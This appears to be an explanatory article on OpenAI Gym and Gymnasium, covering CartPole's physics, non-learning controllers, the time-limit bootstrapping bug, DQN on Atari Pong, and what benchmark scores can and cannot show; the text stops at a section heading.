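# OpenAI Gym as a test of reinforcement learning: what CartPole and Atari Pong results do and do not establish

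## What OpenAI Gym is and how a result on it is produced

OpenAI Gym is a free software toolkit for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward. OpenAI released it as a public beta in April 2016. It provides simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, playing the Atari game Pong or making a jointed robot walk, through one programming interface, so a learning program written for one task can run on another with little change. By October 2022 users had installed it more than 43 million times and more than 4,500 academic works had cited it, according to the Farama Foundation (2022), the nonprofit that now maintains its successor, Gymnasium.

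Researchers often publish scores on these tasks and use the scores to support quite different claims. Which claims a score can support depends on how it was produced.

### Agent, environment and the loop between them

Reinforcement learning involves an agent, which is the learning program, and an environment, which is the simulated task. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the agent pushes left or right and earns one point for every step the pole stays up. It isn't told which pushes were correct, so it has to work that out from the points.

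An episode is one play of the task from start to finish. The return, usually called the score, is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. A policy can be deterministic, always giving the same action for the same observation, or it can assign each action a probability and draw one at random. Training changes the policy to increase the return.

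In the current version of the software, a single episode looks roughly like this, adapted from the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* page:

```
env = gym.make("CartPole-v1")
observation, info = env.reset(seed=7)
score, over = 0, False
while not over:
    action = policy(observation)
    observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    score += reward
    over = terminated or truncated
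```

The `reset` call starts an episode and `step` carries out one action. The researcher writes the `policy` function and the code that improves it. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), the paper that accompanied the release, explains that Gym standardises only the environment so that it can support both learning programs that update after every step and those that first collect a large batch of experience.

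The two flags at the end of the `step` line affect what the agent learns. An episode terminates when the task itself ends, such as when the pole falls, and is truncated when a time limit cuts it off. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in *Gymnasium* with a car race. If crossing the line after the last lap terminates the episode, the best policy may cross at a speed that would crash the car into the wall a second later, because nothing after the line counts. If a time limit truncates the episode instead, the agent learns to drive as though the race will go on.

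### The same thing in symbols

The theory behind the loop models the environment as a Markov decision process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines it by five items, (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

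The agent's goal is a policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s and following π.

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Researchers normally report the undiscounted sum of rewards, so the quantity an algorithm maximises in training often differs slightly from the reported score.

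In many tasks the agent does not receive the whole state. For example, a still photograph of a swinging pole shows its angle but not which way it is moving. A partially observable Markov decision process models such tasks by adding a set of possible observations Ω, an observation function O that gives the probability of each observation in a given state, and a distribution μ of starting states. Towers and colleagues map these onto the code. `reset` draws a state s from μ and returns an observation from O(s). `step` draws the next state s′ from T and returns an observation from O(s′) and the reward R(s, a, s′). Their list does not include the discount γ, which in Gym is a setting of the learning algorithm that the experimenter chooses.

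Most algorithms people run on Gym belong to one of two families. One is value-based learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the discounted return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Each step of experience moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the discount factor γ times the highest estimate for the next state. DQN (deep Q-network) does this with a neural network.

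Policy-gradient learning adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. It does this by gradient ascent on Gₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ), where Gₜ is the discounted return from step t onwards. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common version that keeps each adjustment small, which limits how much one misleading batch of episodes can damage the policy.

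Chance affects a training run in several places, including the network's starting weights, the starting state of each episode and any random actions the agent takes to explore. The random seed is the number that fixes these chance elements, and running the same method with a different seed often gives a different score. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen by the experimenter, not learned by the program, such as γ, the size of the network or the learning rate (how far each update moves the network's weights). An experimenter can try many hyperparameter values and seeds and publish only the best result, and nothing in the loop above would reveal this.

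### The 2016 release and its scoreboards

In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave two reasons for building Gym. Existing collections of tasks had too little variety and were often hard to set up. Researchers also often used slightly different versions of what was nominally the same task, and a small change in the reward function or the set of allowed actions can make a task much easier or harder.

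Gym gives each task a version number so that people don't compare scores from different versions. Brockman and colleagues promised to raise the number whenever a task's behaviour changed, so a changed CartPole-v0 would become CartPole-v1. The maintainers still follow this rule. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, they moved a small taxi-driving task to v4 in April 2026 after finding that its rain setting did not behave as documented.

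The 2016 paper also asked users to report how fast a method learns as well as how well it ends up performing. Final performance is the average return per episode once learning is complete. Learning speed, or sample complexity, is the amount of experience the method needs, which can be measured by counting episodes until the average return passes a threshold. The paper argued that anyone with enough computing power can raise a final score, so a comparison of final scores may reflect differences in computing power. Its suggested thresholds were admittedly ad hoc, for example 90% of what a very heavily trained agent achieves. For Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, the OpenAI Gym wiki's *Leaderboard* counts the task as solved at an average return of 200 over 100 consecutive episodes, and the entries range from 16 to 499,474 episodes of learning.

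Gym's website had a public scoreboard for each task, but its designers wanted something closer to peer review than to a contest. In its announcement, OpenAI told users that "what matters for research isn't your score" and warned that people could overfit to a task or craft a solution by hand. Brockman and colleagues asked everyone who submitted a result to attach a write-up with the algorithm, the parameters and a link to the code.

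Gym had no hidden test set. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the organisers of a benchmark can keep some test answers hidden. The equivalent in reinforcement learning would be to run every user's code on environments it had never met, which "OpenAI Gym", the paper introducing the toolkit, said would take too much computation. Agents were therefore trained and scored on the same task, and the only way to find out whether a method had overfitted, for instance through endless tuning of its parameters, was to read the code and the write-up and make a judgement.

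Two entries on the wiki page show why a score should be read alongside the method behind it. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, and one entry is listed as solving the task after 0 episodes. Its author had written a formula for the right pushes, so no learning took place. The entry is labelled as a preset policy, but the number alone could be mistaken for extremely fast learning. In Car Racing, where the threshold is an average of 900, one user reported 901. A volunteer read the code and found that it gave back some points when the agent died, a common trick to help training, and that the user had left those points in for the final evaluation. On a re-test the agent scored 820.

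OpenAI's scoreboard site no longer existed by February 2018, and version 0.9.6 of Gym deleted the code for it, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes*. The wiki page, which anyone could edit, replaced it.

### From Gym to Gymnasium

OpenAI put few resources into Gym after the launch, and by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it. In early 2021 the company handed control to a group of volunteers who had built a similar library for tasks with several agents. They found that Gym often failed even to install. In October 2022 the group announced the Farama Foundation and released Gymnasium, a copy of Gym that it would maintain. Users could switch by changing one line of their code.

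The contents have shifted over the years, as the table shows.

| Family of tasks | In the 2016 beta | In Gymnasium now |
|---|---|---|
| Classic control | Yes | CartPole, Acrobot, Mountain Car, Pendulum |
| Toy text | Yes | Blackjack, Taxi, Cliff Walking, Frozen Lake |
| Simulated robots (MuJoCo physics engine) | Yes | Eleven tasks |
| Box2D (a two-dimensional physics engine) | No, added soon after | Bipedal Walker, Car Racing, Lunar Lander |
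| Atari games | Yes | Through a separate package since October 2024 |
| Algorithmic (adding numbers, reversing sequences) | Yes | No, moved out in September 2021 |
| Board games (Go against a fixed program) | Yes | No, dropped in February 2018 |

The Atari games run on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which is built on an Atari 2600 emulator. Towers, Terry and Kwiatkowski (2024), in *Gymnasium v1.0*, describe how Gym relied for years on a copy of a copy of the ALE and never received fixes made to the original, while DeepMind used its own modified version. The ALE's original developers worried, with reason, about whether researchers could reproduce each other's results, but there is now one shared version.

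Language-model developers have also borrowed the interface. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) builds text games, coding problems and mathematics tasks around the same `reset` and `step` calls. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a similar interface for training agents that write code and browse the web.

### Four kinds of claim

A score from this loop can be evidence about the code, a learning method, one trained agent, or safety, but a claim about each needs different evidence.

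An implementation claim is that the code does what the description of the algorithm prescribes. Towers and colleagues recommend the classic control tasks as a quick check for this, and a DQN program that never learns to balance the pole probably has a bug. A good score is weaker evidence that the code is correct. Until September 2022, Gym by default returned a single flag, `done`, for both termination and truncation. Many programmers took it to mean termination, so their code ran without errors but learned from wrong targets, which gave no future value to a pole still upright at the time limit. In July 2022, the maintainers looked at the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one handled the case correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*.

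A method claim is a claim that algorithm A learns better than algorithm B. Supporting one requires the same version of the task and the same amount of experience for both algorithms, comparable effort in tuning their hyperparameters, and enough random seeds to tell a real difference from luck. Even then, the result applies only to the tasks compared, and an advantage on CartPole is little evidence of an advantage on Pong.

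Claims about a trained agent concern one finished policy, and usually say that it copes with change, such as a new starting position, another opponent, or a level it has never met. The standard Gym loop barely tests this, because training and scoring differ only by chance variation within the same task. An agent that had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action during training but is not what the task is about, would score just as high. Detecting a shortcut requires a held-out test, an evaluation on levels or variations that the agent did not see in training. Gym's designers had decided that roughly this kind of test would take too many resources.

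The return is a poor guide to whether an agent is safe, meaning that it avoids harm, because the return counts only what the designer wrote into the reward function. If the reward for a simulated runner depends on speed alone, a reckless runner and a careful one get the same score at the same speed. DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* introduced nine small grid tasks, each with a performance function in addition to its reward function, so that the experimenter can measure good behaviour separately from the score. Gym once had a group of "safety" tasks, but OpenAI was not maintaining them and removed them in February 2018, along with the board games.

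## Balancing a pole on a cart: the CartPole task

CartPole, Gym's pole-balancing task, is almost half a century older than Gym. In 1968 Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers published BOXES, a program that learned to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. BOXES divided the possible states of the cart and pole into regions, the boxes, and learned which way to push in each. It got feedback only when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track.

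Learning from failures alone is hard, since the fall often comes long after the push that caused it. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, handled the delay with two neuron-like units. One chose the pushes, and the other learned which regions of the state space tended to lead to failure, so the program could penalize a push as soon as it led into a bad region. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), ran this learner with 162 regions. It typically failed about 70 times before it kept the pole up for 10,000 steps, or 3.3 minutes of simulated time. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, got the learner to learn on a real pendulum.

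### The task in numbers

Gym's version follows the 1983 paper, according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page. Its physical constants match those in Anderson's C code, which Colorado State University hosts, but it leaves out the small amount of friction in the early simulations. Gym also gives the agent four raw measurements instead of sorting them into boxes first. The 1983 learner received a penalty at failure and nothing otherwise, whereas Gym gives a reward of 1 for every step, including the step on which the pole falls. An optional setting restores the old reward.

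| Observed number | Value at the start | Range the software declares | Episode ends beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position, x | random, within ±0.05 | ±4.8 | ±2.4 |
| Cart velocity, ẋ | random, within ±0.05 | unlimited | no limit |
| Pole angle, θ, in radians | random, within ±0.05 | ±0.418 (24°) | ±0.2095 (12°) |
| Pole's angular velocity, θ̇ | random, within ±0.05 | unlimited | no limit |

The declared observation ranges are twice as wide as the failure limits so that the last observation, made when the pole has already tipped too far, still falls inside them. At each step the agent must push the cart left or right, always with the same force.

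The cart has a mass M of 1.0, the pole has a mass m of 0.1 and a half-length l of 0.5, gravity g is 9.8 and the force F is +10 or −10. In the units that Selfridge and colleagues used, those are kilograms, metres and newtons. The equations of motion below come from the source code of Gymnasium 1.4.0, which Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, reprints:

a = (F + m l θ̇² sin θ) / (M + m)

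θ̈ = (g sin θ − a cos θ) / [ l (4/3 − m cos² θ / (M + m)) ]

ẍ = a − m l θ̈ cos θ / (M + m)

Here θ̈ is the pole's angular acceleration, ẍ is the cart's acceleration, and a is a quantity that appears in the other two lines. In the second line, gravity tips the pole further over while the push at its base swings it back.

The program then moves time forward by 0.02 seconds. It adds 0.02 times the old velocity to each position, and 0.02 times the acceleration to each velocity. This is Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate motion.

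### One step by hand

Suppose the pole leans 0.05 radians (about 3°) to the right, nothing is moving, and the agent pushes right. The θ̇² term is zero, so a = 10 / 1.1 = 9.09. The numerator of the second equation is 9.8 × 0.04998 − 9.09 × 0.99875 = 0.49 − 9.08 = −8.59, and the denominator is 0.5 × (1.3333 − 0.0907) = 0.621. The angular acceleration is −8.59 / 0.621, about −13.8 radians per second squared. The minus sign means the pole swings back towards upright. The cart accelerates to the right at 9.72 metres per second squared.

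After 0.02 seconds the cart's velocity is 0.194 and the pole's angular velocity is −0.276. The position and angle have not changed, because Euler's method updated them using the old velocities, which were zero. They start to change on the next step.

A push to the left would have given an angular acceleration of +15.4 and made the lean worse, while gravity alone would have given only +0.79. Ignoring the small θ̇² term, a push can reverse the pole's fall whenever tan θ is less than F / ((M + m) g). With Gym's constants, this holds for any lean up to about 43°, well beyond the 12° at which the episode ends.

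### Rules that balance the pole without learning

A controller this strong doesn't need to be clever. One rule that works is to compute

s = 1.0x + 1.7ẋ + 19θ + 3.5θ̇

and push right if s is positive and left if it is negative. In the example above, s starts at 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, so the rule pushes right. After that step s is 0.31, and the rule pushes right again. After the second step the pole is still leaning right, at 0.044 radians, but it is swinging back at 0.55 radians per second, and s has fallen to −0.43. The rule now pushes left, which slows the swing before the pole passes upright and falls the other way.

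The sign on x is correct, even though it gives a cart that has drifted to the right an extra nudge to the right. The nudge tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to move left to stay under it, which brings it back towards the centre.

Kundu got this rule by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the task's documentation and source code and asking it to write the weights of a neural network that balances the pole, without running anything. In each of three attempts, the model wrote essentially the same rule, using one unit and only six non-zero numbers out of 4,610. All three networks averaged the maximum score of 500 over 100 episodes, whereas an agent that pushes at random lasts 22.5 steps on average, less than half a second. The model explained that the weights match the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory, so it was applying textbook knowledge rather than discovering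 something new.

People have also found such rules by random guessing. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, drew 10,000 small networks with random weights and ran each for 20 episodes of CartPole-v0 without any training. The simplest networks had eight weights and no hidden layer. They compute one weighted sum for each action and take the action with the larger sum, which is equivalent to checking the sign of a single weighted sum like s. More than 3% of these networks averaged above 195 out of 200, the score that counts as solving the task, and the best reached 200.

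Only the signs and proportions of the weights matter in such a rule, because multiplying all of them by the same positive number changes no decision. A random draw gives all four weights the same signs as the rule above one time in 16, which makes a success rate of 3% less surprising. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p draws on average. Guessing weights for CartPole should therefore take at most about 33 draws on average, and 100 draws would give a better than 95% chance of at least one success. Oller and colleagues call the task trivial and doubt that it suits tests of sophisticated algorithms.

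Guessing did less well on two of Gym's other classic control tasks. In Mountain Car, where the agent also sees only a few numbers, the best of their networks without bias terms scored −120.2, short of the −110 that counts as solved. On Pendulum the best score was −635 against a target of −140. So guessing works on CartPole because CartPole is easy, and not all small tasks are this easy.

Augmented random search (ARS) tries random changes to a policy's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that scored better. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana and colleagues (2022) compared ARS with the more usual learning algorithms DQN, PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO) on the standard CartPole task. All four got a perfect normalised score of 1.0.

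### What "solved" means

The two versions of the task differ only in their time limit and reward threshold. An episode lasts at most 200 steps (four simulated seconds) in CartPole-v0 and 500 steps (ten seconds) in CartPole-v1. Gym sets the threshold at 195 for v0 and 475 for v1. By convention, an agent has solved the task when its average total reward over 100 consecutive episodes reaches the threshold.

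An agent can average 475 even if it drops the pole halfway through 10 of 100 episodes, provided it keeps the pole up for the full ten seconds in the other 90. Averaging still matters, because a lucky starting position can be enough for a perfect episode. Oller and colleagues found that many of their networks with low average scores had a few perfect episodes for this reason.

The official documentation has been inconsistent about the rules. One version of the Farama Foundation page put the v1 threshold at 475 and another put it at 500, the highest possible score. A comment in the source code that Kundu reprints also gives 500. An agent that falls once in 100 episodes fails under a threshold of 500 but easily passes under the registered threshold of 475. The current page separates the two numbers. The documentation has also misstated the failure angle, and the GitHub revision history of the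 old CartPole-v0 wiki page includes two corrections to make the stated angles match the code. The declared range of 24° is easy to confuse with the failure limit of 12°. A paper that reports a "solved" CartPole should therefore state the version, the threshold and the number of episodes in the average.

The maximum score also creates a ceiling effect, because the score cannot show which of two methods is better once both reach 500. The ceiling is low by the standards of the 1980s, when the learner had to last 10,000 steps. A policy that lets the cart drift slowly off the track after 12 seconds would get a perfect score on v1.

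Methods that all reach the maximum score can be compared only by how fast they get there, and that measure depends on the researcher's choices. Oller and colleagues point out that a count of training episodes leaves out those spent tuning hyperparameters, which are often numerous. The result also depends on when training stops. Kundu trained PPO on CartPole-v1 and measured an average score of 495.3 after 100,000 steps, 275.7 after a million and 500 after five million. PPO would count as having solved the task at the first checkpoint but not at the second. Kundu used a single seed, so the dip may be specific to that run rather than typical of PPO.

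### The time limit and the value of an upright pole

The time limit can also damage training itself, if the code treats a pole that is still upright at the limit as one that has fallen. A value-based method such as DQN needs a different target for each ending, as Towers and colleagues explain:

- if the episode terminated: target = r
- if it was truncated, or is still going: target = r + γ × (highest estimate for the next state)

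CartPole is simple enough to calculate the error when a program treats the time limit as a real ending. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, a pole that never falls is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. On the last step before the time limit, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The program instead uses a target of 1, the same as for a pole that has just tilted past its angle limit. The error spreads to earlier steps because each estimate depends on the next one. A balanced pole 100 steps before the time limit would be valued at about 63 instead of 100.

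The agent can't tell these cases apart because its four observations don't include the step number. A nearly upright pole looks the same at step 200 as at step 499, but the target is near 100 at step 200 and 1 at step 499. The agent's estimate ends up somewhere in between, depending on how often it sees each case.

The bug is easy to miss because an untrained agent drops the pole after about 20 steps and never reaches the time limit. The bad targets appear only once the agent performs well, and they increase as it improves. A programmer might then see the score rise and later fall, and blame the learning rate. Under the 1983 reward, the same mistake does almost no harm, because the return for a pole that never falls is zero whether or not the episode ends at the time limit.

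CartPole's own `step` function always returns false for truncation. `make` adds the time limit by putting a wrapper around the task, and without that wrapper episodes can run indefinitely.

### Changing the pole, the cart and gravity

Every result so far concerns one pole, one cart and one strength of gravity. Jayawardana and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for talking about pole balancing in general while testing a single case of it. They built 576 variants of CartPole from every combination of four pole lengths (0.05 to 5), four cart masses (0.1 to 10), four pole masses (0.01 to 1), three force settings (1, 50 and 100) and three strengths of gravity (0.1, 9.8 and 19.6).

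The four methods that tied on the standard task performed differently on this family of variants. PPO solved 61% of the variants optimally and TRPO 56%, while DQN did much worse and ARS did worst. Nearly 17% of the variants were solved by none of the methods.

Some of those variants may be impossible for any controller. If the force setting of 1 means one newton, then with the heaviest cart, normal gravity and the standard pole, a push can reverse the pole's fall only at leans below about 0.01 radians, and starting leans go up to 0.05. In that case, physical limits partly explain the 17%, and the 61% understates how well PPO did on the variants it could have solved. The ranking also gives every variant equal weight, and Jayawardana and colleagues warn that a different weighting can change the ranking. Still, the four methods that tied on the standard task differed widely across the variants.

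That study compares algorithms. Selfridge and colleagues had studied a separate question in 1985, whether a trained policy still works after the task changes. They trained their learner until it could balance the standard pole for 10,000 steps, then changed the task and let it keep learning. The table's last column gives the total failures over all training stages, starting with the standard task.

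| Change to the task | Failures when learning the new task from scratch | Failures when learning the standard task first |
|---|---|---|
| Pole ten times heavier | 86 | 68 + 20 = 88 |
| Pole two-thirds as long and as heavy | 119 | 67 + 6 = 73 |
| Track 2 metres long instead of 4.8 | more than 250 | 64 + 4 + 9 + 5 = 82 |

The track was shortened in stages, to 4, 3 and then 2 metres. Starting from an easier version helped a lot with the short track and the shorter pole. With the heavier pole it did not reduce the total number of failures, though an agent that had already learned the standard task needed only 20 more.

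In all three cases the learner failed again before it met the standard on the changed task. The clearest failure to transfer came when one push was stronger than the other, 12 newtons against 8, which is roughly like tilting the track. A learner trained on one tilt did badly on the opposite tilt, but after several rounds of training on each in turn it could handle both without failing.

### Which claims a CartPole score supports

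CartPole has a low maximum score and can be solved by guessing, so it looks like a poor test of how good an algorithm is, but it may still help researchers understand how an algorithm behaves. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes demonstrations, which show that a system can do something impressive, from scientific studies, which should aim to understand an algorithm's behavior rather than show that it is good. It compares such studies to timing a laboratory rat in a maze to find out how rats learn.

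A small task suits that purpose because an experimenter can repeat it many times. Patterson and colleagues note that researchers now often test large agents on dozens of tasks, with the equivalent of 30 days of play on each, and that experiments this large often conflict with the need for statistical evidence. Oller and colleagues ran 200,000 episodes of CartPole with their simplest network in a little over three minutes on one 32-core machine.

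CartPole is also useful for finding faults because its correct values are known. With γ = 0.99, no state can be worth more than 100, so an estimate of 300 for an upright pole means the algorithm is overestimating. An estimate of 70 from an agent that never drops the pole suggests that the code treats the time limit as a fall. In a large game, nobody knows the correct values, so the same faults would be much harder to spot.

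CartPole results are therefore most useful as evidence that an algorithm was implemented correctly, but a program that balances the pole may still contain the time-limit bug or other bugs that don't cause failure on such an easy task.

CartPole results are weak evidence for claims about a method. A fair comparison of learning speed can show that one algorithm learns CartPole faster, but the result doesn't carry over even to other simple control tasks. Kundu's PPO agent ended with a perfect score on CartPole but never reached the flag in Mountain Car, where its score was still the minimum of −200 after five million steps. The reward in Mountain Car doesn't reflect progress until the car first reaches the top, so the task tests exploration, which CartPole barely requires.

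To find out whether a trained agent copes with a heavier pole or a tilted track, a researcher has to make that change and run the same policy without further training.

CartPole's reward only counts steps, so the score can't support a safety claim either. To influence how their learner balanced the pole, Selfridge and colleagues penalised it for letting the pole come within 1° of vertical, with a penalty one-tenth the size of the one for failing. The share of time the pole spent there dropped from 22% to 8%. When they raised the penalty, the share fell further, but the learner also failed more often, because the penalty for crashing the cart into the end of the track was now smaller by comparison.

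## Learning Atari Pong from the screen

A CartPole agent receives four numbers that completely describe the cart and pole, whereas a Pong agent receives an image of the screen. The Pong agent has to learn which pixels are the ball and which are the paddles, guided only by the points it wins and loses.

### The game as the agent meets it

Pong is a version of table tennis in which each side moves a paddle up and down. A player scores when the other side misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent controls the right paddle and a program built into the game controls the left one, so the agent faces the same opponent in every game. The reward is 1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost, so the return is the agent's points minus its opponent's, from −21 to 21. An agent that moves at random averages about −20.7, which is roughly one point won every three games. An average of 20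 means winning by about 21 to 1.

People played Pong on the Atari with a knob that they could turn by any amount. The ALE replaces the knob with a few fixed moves. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that such changes can make a game easier or harder than its designers intended. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page lists six actions, which are three paddle movements (up, down and stay), each with or without the fire button that starts play after a reset.

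### From television picture to network input

The emulator produces 60 colour pictures, or frames, a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Researchers rarely feed these to the agent unprocessed. Most follow a preprocessing method developed in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the DeepMind paper that introduced DQN, and in its 2015 sequel in *Nature*.

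The first step is frame skipping, in which the agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and the emulator repeats it in between. The agent therefore makes 15 decisions a second instead of 60. Running the emulator takes far less computation than running the neural network, so skipping lets the agent play about four times as many games in the same computing time. It also puts fewer decisions between a move and its result, which makes learning easier.

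Atari games sometimes drew an object only on every other frame. Television screens of the 1970s faded slowly enough to hide this flicker, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains, but an agent that looks at one frame in four may never see the object. In 2013 the lasers in Space Invaders disappeared for this reason, so Mnih and colleagues had to use every third frame in that game. The later recipe merges the last two frames of each group of four by keeping the higher value of each pixel, so an object drawn on either frame shows up.

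The program then converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels, which cuts 100,800 numbers to 7,056. A single picture shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the agent receives a stack of the last four processed pictures, covering about a quarter of a second of play. Castro trained DQN with different amounts of skipping and stacking on five Atari games and found that these settings can change the scores a lot.

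The last step is reward clipping, which turns every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1. Scores differ greatly from game to game, and clipping lets one learning rate work for every game. It also removes the difference between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000. Pong's rewards are already 1 and −1, so clipping changes nothing there. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), an agent that rescaled its learning targets instead of clipping rewards scored 20.6 in Pong, against 20.9 for a similar agent with clipping.

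Most implementations also start each game with a random number of idle actions, up to 30, because the emulator has no randomness of its own.

### How DQN learns

In Pong, DQN treats the stack of four pictures as the state s in Q(s, a). It estimates Q with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, so the same filter can detect the ball anywhere on the screen. The 2015 network has three layers of filters (32 of 8 × 8, 64 of 4 × 4 and 64 of 3 × 3), then a layer of 512 units, then one output for each action. With Pong's six actions, it has about 1.7 million weights, whereas a rule that balances CartPole needs four. Because each action has its own output, the network can estimate the values of all six actions in a single pass.

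Training repeats four steps. The numbers are the settings in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which uses the 2015 network.

1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε it takes a random one. ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps.
2. The program stores the stack, the action, the clipped reward and the next stack as one record in a replay memory, which holds the latest million records.
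3. After every fourth action, the program draws 32 records at random and adjusts the network's weights to bring its estimates closer to their targets.
4. Every 10,000 steps, the program copies the weights into a second network, the target network, whose only job is to calculate the targets.

For one record, the target y and the change to the weights are:

y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), or y = r if the game has ended

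θ ← θ + α [ y − Q(s, a; θ) ] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

θ stands for the weights of the main network and θ⁻ for those of the target network. The learning rate α is 0.00025 and γ is 0.99. The gradient ∇Q is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the estimate fastest.

Suppose the ball is coming towards the agent, the network's estimate for "up" is 0.50, and nobody scores on this step. If the target network's highest estimate for the next stack is 0.60, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594. The estimate for "up" is 0.094 below the target, so the update raises it slightly. The reward appears only when someone misses, and its effect then spreads backwards one record at a time. If a shot wins the point 40 decisions later, that point adds 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, to the value of the shot.

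The agent uses a replay memory because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A network that learned from them in order would keep fitting itself to the current rally. The policy also affects which data the agent sees. An agent that drifted towards the top of the screen would train mostly on balls that arrive there, and its estimates for the rest could get worse. Random draws from a million records mix old situations with new ones. The agent draws 32 records for every four new ones, so it uses each record about eight times on average. When DeepMind's researchers switched the memory off, performance fell severely, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

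The target network reduces another kind of feedback. The stacks s and s′ look almost the same, so an update that raises the estimate for s tends to raise the estimates for s′ too, which raises the target. Freezing the target network for 10,000 steps at a time slows this feedback. The 2013 algorithm had a replay memory but no target network, and Mnih and colleagues still saw no runaway estimates in their seven games.

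DQN also tends to overestimate action values, because taking the maximum favours actions whose estimates are too high. If m actions are equally good and each estimate has a random error spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. For Pong's six actions that is 5/7, or about 0.71. Double DQN reduces this overestimation by choosing the best next action with one network and estimating its value with the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reports a Pong score of 21.0 for Double DQN and 18.9 for the original DQN.

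### What the 2013 result added

The 2013 paper compared DQN with earlier programs, a human expert and random play. These were the Pong scores:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Random moves | −20.4 |
| Sarsa, a linear method with hand-designed image features | −19 |
| Contingency, the same with a learned map of what the agent controls | −17 |
| HyperNEAT, evolved networks that see a colour map of the screen (best game) | −16 |
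| Human expert, median after about two hours of practice | −3 |
| HyperNEAT with a hand-written object detector (best game) | 19 |
| DQN, average | 20 |

HyperNEAT had already scored 19 on Pong, so DQN's 20 was not a large advance in score. But HyperNEAT needed a person to write code that located the objects on the screen, and it scored −16 without that code, whereas DQN learned to find the objects itself.

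The larger advance was that one design learned seven games, using the same network structure, learning algorithm and hyperparameters for all of them except for the frame skip in Space Invaders. DQN beat earlier methods on six of the games and the human expert on three (Breakout, Enduro and Pong). It scored far below the human on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and Mnih and colleagues attributed this to the longer-range strategy these games need. Pong looks like one of the easier games for this kind of learner, because the result of a shot arrives within seconds.

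### Measuring Pong against a human

The 2015 paper extended the test to 49 games. Since a good score in one game means nothing in another, it used the human-normalised score:

100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Pong, DQN scored 18.9, random play scored −20.7 and a professional games tester scored 9.3. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, DQN's score is (18.9 + 20.7) / (9.3 + 20.7) = 39.6 / 30.0 = 132%.

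That percentage depends heavily on which human the agent is compared with. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a human score of 14.6 for the same game, while the 2013 expert scored −3. The table compares the same agent with all three human scores, using −20.7 for random play each time.

| Human reference | DQN's 18.9 becomes | A perfect 21 becomes |
|---|---|---|
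| −3 (2013) | 224% | 236% |
| 9.3 (2015, *Nature*) | 132% | 139% |
| 14.6 (2015, dueling networks) | 112% | 118% |

People still mix up the references. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, use a reference score of 14.6 and credit it to the *Nature* paper, whose figure was 9.3. The last column also shows that Pong's maximum score is low even after normalisation. DQN reached 1,327% in Breakout, but no agent can pass 139% in Pong with the *Nature* reference. This matters when researchers average scores over many games.

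DQN's Pong score also depends on how the test games begin. It dropped from 18.9 to 16.2 with "human starts", where each test game begins from a position that a person reached. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%, DQN scored 102% on that test.

Published scores can also come from an unusually good point in training. The double Q-learning experiments tested the agent after every million steps and kept the best policy, so a 50-million-step run had about 50 chances to produce a good score.

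### How much play it takes

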